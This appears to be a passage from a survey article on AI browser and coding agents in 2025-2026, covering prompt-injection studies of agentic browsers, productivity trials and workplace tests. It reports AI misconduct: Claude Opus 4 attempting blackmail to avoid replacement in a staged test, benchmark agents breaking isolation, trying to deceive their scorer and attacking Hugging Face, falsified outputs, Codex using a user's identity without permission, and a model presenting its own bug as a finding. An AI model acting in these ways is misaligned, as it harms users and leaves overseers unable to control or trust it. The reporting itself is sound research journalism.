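| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
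| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four could read data on one site and enter it on another, which is what an attacker needs to steal data across sites. In those browsers, the same-origin policy was only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. On Atlas, the researchers stole data both from an embedded page and from the page around it. Theft from the surrounding page is more worrying, because a malicious advertisement could steal from the page that displays it. Sensitive sites often forbid other sites to embed them, which makes theft from an embedded page harder.

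OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The objection has some force, because the researchers themselves asked the agents to do what a page instructed when testing whether they would obey it. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. The study is therefore much better evidence of what an attacker could do with a hijacked agent than of how hard it is to hijack one.

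A browser agent can endanger users even when it has not been hijacked. The test pages stated which animals a fictional Alice liked, and near the end Comet listed seven animals gathered from several pages. An agent that mixes information from different pages in this way could read a false telephone number on a fraudulent site and later present it as the bank's.

Microsoft helped pay for the research, and its Edge browser was among the safer ones tested. But the researchers also reported that Edge's agent was the only one to read tabs from different sites without asking. In their paper, they recommend that users avoid these browsers for now. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution and single out Claude for Chrome, which could run its own code inside web pages.

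The results support the main comparison made by the experts in Zeff's story, since four of the seven browsers weakened a protection that ordinary browsers provide. The other three largely kept that protection by doing less. Firefox's agent, the least risky, could do little more than summarise text.

### Later defences

Security specialists increasingly wanted limits enforced outside the model. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) urges developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a working version for an open-source browser. This version eliminated policy violations on the researchers' own benchmark and added 2% to 6% to the running time, with no clear loss of usefulness. The result is encouraging for preventing data theft between sites, but such a rule can't stop a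 malicious email from getting an agent to delete a user's other emails, because the message and the inbox belong to the same site.

OpenAI closed Atlas on 9 August 2026. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) attributed the decision to OpenAI cutting side projects, so the closure is not evidence that the security warnings were right. The browsing agent moved to OpenAI's desktop app and a Chrome extension. That month, TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* cited recent research in which malicious pages tricked browsing agents into exposing login details.

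Anthropic made more measurable progress. Its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reports that none of the attacks in the test developed for the pilot succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The company retired that test and hired professionals to devise stronger attacks. These succeeded 17.6% of the time against an older model, Opus 4.5, and the best safeguards of November 2025 reduced the rate only to 16.7%. With the newest safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in cases Anthropic considered minor.

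The fall from 11.2% is real, but the result for Opus 4.5 shows how quickly a defence can become less effective when attackers improve. Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target", but it was confident enough to let Claude act in the browser without the user approving each step. A classifier now compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match, although users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

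## Coding agents and the move to wider autonomy, 2025 to 2026

Programmers let agents work with little supervision sooner than web users did, partly because a mistake in code is usually easier to catch and undo than a mistaken email or purchase. A coding agent writes, runs and changes software in the same loop as a browser agent, but it works on files and typed commands instead of web pages.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reproduces a bug in a function that splits text into sentences. The function returned three sentences for "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" because it treated every exclamation mark as an ending. An agent asked to fix this would search the project for the function and read it. It would then write a short test that passes only if the function returns one sentence, and run it to confirm that it fails.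 Next, it would edit the function and run the test again. If the test still failed, the error message would go back to the model, which would try another edit. Once the test passed, the agent would run the project's older tests to check whether it had broken anything else, then hand the change to a person for review.

The tests take almost no resources to run and don't need the user's attention, so the agent can catch many of its mistakes before it builds on them. Developers also keep earlier versions of their files and can discard a bad change. An agent that books flights has neither advantage, since no test fails when it picks April instead of March. That difference largely explains why coding was the first area where agents sold well.

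Willison used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a JavaScript version of a Python program that reads web pages. The translation took four and a half hours. A large public collection of tests for such programs already existed, so he could check the result without reading every line. Few projects have tests that thorough. Code can also pass every test and still be slow, insecure or hard for the next programmer to change.

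### Claude Code, Codex and Zeff's feature

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, Anthropic had led in coding for a little over a year when OpenAI responded with GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for its own agent.

Many programmers noticed a jump in coding agents' abilities at the end of 2025. Willison thought that small improvements in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had suddenly made much harder problems solvable. Karpathy, who had earlier spoken of a decade of agents, said that coding agents went from basically not working to basically working in December, though they still needed direction and oversight. *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, a round-up from early 2026, presents his view alongside that of a sceptic who thought only the attention had changed. Karpathy's view is more plausible,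 because a small gain at each step hardly shows on a short job but adds up over a long one.

The same round-up quotes an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits, or saved changes, on GitHub. The true share was higher, because the estimate counts only commits labelled as Claude Code's. SemiAnalysis also forecast that Anthropic was adding revenue faster than OpenAI. These figures are good evidence of demand, but they don't measure how good the code was or whether it soon needed replacing.

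In March 2026 WIRED published Zeff's feature "Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code", which reportedly drew on more than 30 sources. That sourcing gives broad support to an account of how OpenAI saw its position and responded, but not to conclusions about how reliably Codex works.

Others had already described the contest in similar terms. In Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* (2026), published in January, the writer said he still liked Codex for complex, detailed work but did most of his coding in Claude Code, and that he was not alone. When OpenAI released a Codex app for the Mac, Altman himself joined the press call, where a reporter said Claude Code was having its "ChatGPT moment", according to Sources' *OpenAI takes aim at Anthropic's coding mojo*.

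This commentary is mostly about competition. Programmers' preferences are some evidence of reliability, because people tend to drop tools that waste their time, but price, speed and habit also affect those preferences. The commentary's remarks on supervision suggest that people still had to provide some. According to Sources, OpenAI's employees called it "babysitting" when Codex worked on its own during a meeting. At an event to promote Codex, Chris Nicholson of OpenAI spoke of keeping people responsible for every line of code a company releases.

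OpenAI had nearly caught up by the autumn, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 164 points for software engineering and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 167. Both companies have since released newer models.

Tests don't catch some of the kinds of failure in the early 2026 round-up. One programmer repeatedly told Codex to make a program faster, and Codex used his identity without permission to call one of Google's models. The round-up also warns against letting an agent run Terraform, a tool for managing servers, because a wrong command could delete an entire database. Coding agents have a confirmation step for risky commands, but Claude Code users who tire of it can turn on a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions".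 Doing so is fairly safe in a disposable copy of a project, but much riskier on a machine that holds passwords or can reach a live database, where the user may be unable to undo the damage.

### Did the agents save time?

Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers. The developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow generative AI on each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tools or none. Most of those who used AI chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

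| Who estimated | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

At that rate, a two-hour task would take about 2 hours and 23 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so a slowdown was likely but its size was very uncertain. The developers' misjudgement matters just as much for reporting on agents, because they had done the work themselves and still thought AI had made them faster. That is a reason to distrust the time savings that users and companies report.

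The trial had a demanding standard for finished work. Another developer usually reviewed each change submitted to a project, and the recorded time included any corrections after the review. An agent that quickly produced code that passed the tests would therefore save no time if the developer spent longer explaining the task and cleaning up the result. But these developers knew their projects unusually well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help.

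A second study, which began in August 2025, suggests that AI sped developers up instead. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, including ten from the original trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced those ten developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

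METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Tasks had also become harder to time, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

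METR therefore thinks that AI probably did speed up developers by early 2026, but says its data is very weak evidence of how much. The 2025 trial is a poor guide to current tools, although its evidence that self-reports can be unreliable still applies. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The reported gain in the value of the work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the gap may come from tasks that people take on only because an agent makes them easy.

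### Work without a test

Much office work has no equivalent of a test suite. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

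Hong and colleagues regard a score of 65% as a failure, because Epoch would reject or send back work of that quality. The score does not mean that the models finished about two-thirds of the tasks. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The program had run, and only someone who understood the experiment's purpose would have noticed that the conclusion was wrong.

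Epoch published another round in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an agent's review of its own work is a poor substitute for an outside check.

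These standards come from one small research organisation, and an agent that falls short of them can still save its user time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that work. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs, from architecture to video editing. It counts a freelance project as automated only if human judges find the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent, running Fable 5, met this standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began.

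### From a staged test to a real break-in

As agents take on longer jobs with less supervision, how they behave when they can't reach a goal by permitted means matters more. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in such a situation and described the result in the model's system card in May 2025. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In a version where the replacement was more capable and shared the model's values, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

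Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model had little choice but to resort to blackmail or accept its replacement. When it had more options, it tended to email pleas to decision-makers instead. The 84% figure therefore does not indicate how often customers would encounter blackmail, but the test did show that the model could resort to it without being asked.

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone having staged the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages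 and files. About 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, agents found a way within four hours to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive or alter the scorer. The attack grew out of those efforts. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

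The Decoder had earlier reported OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although some did look for solutions. Many agents joined even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They treated the automatic check that makes coding agents useful as something to defeat, and the persistence that helps an agent finish a long programming job kept them working on the wrong problem.

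The number of OpenAI agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face surprised outsiders. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts it with an earlier belief that one or two were responsible. The article describes the attack as lasting six days, but the investigators date its start to 11 July, three days after the agents began exchanging messages. It is unclear whether Zeff covered the break-in or the personal agent that OpenAI unveiled that September.

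Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model. The commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it, so the incident is weaker evidence about the agents customers use than about the agents used inside the lab. The investigators found that agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. More than 7% of the records they examined contained falsified output, but all the examples they saw were small tests that were easy to notice.

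OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to AI models. They stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. They had to rely on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, for much of the reading. They could see over a thousand complete records, so their account of that week is fairly strong, but their remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or what happened before and after that week. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

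According to METR, Anthropic has reported similar cases of agents escaping from test environments to cheat. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.
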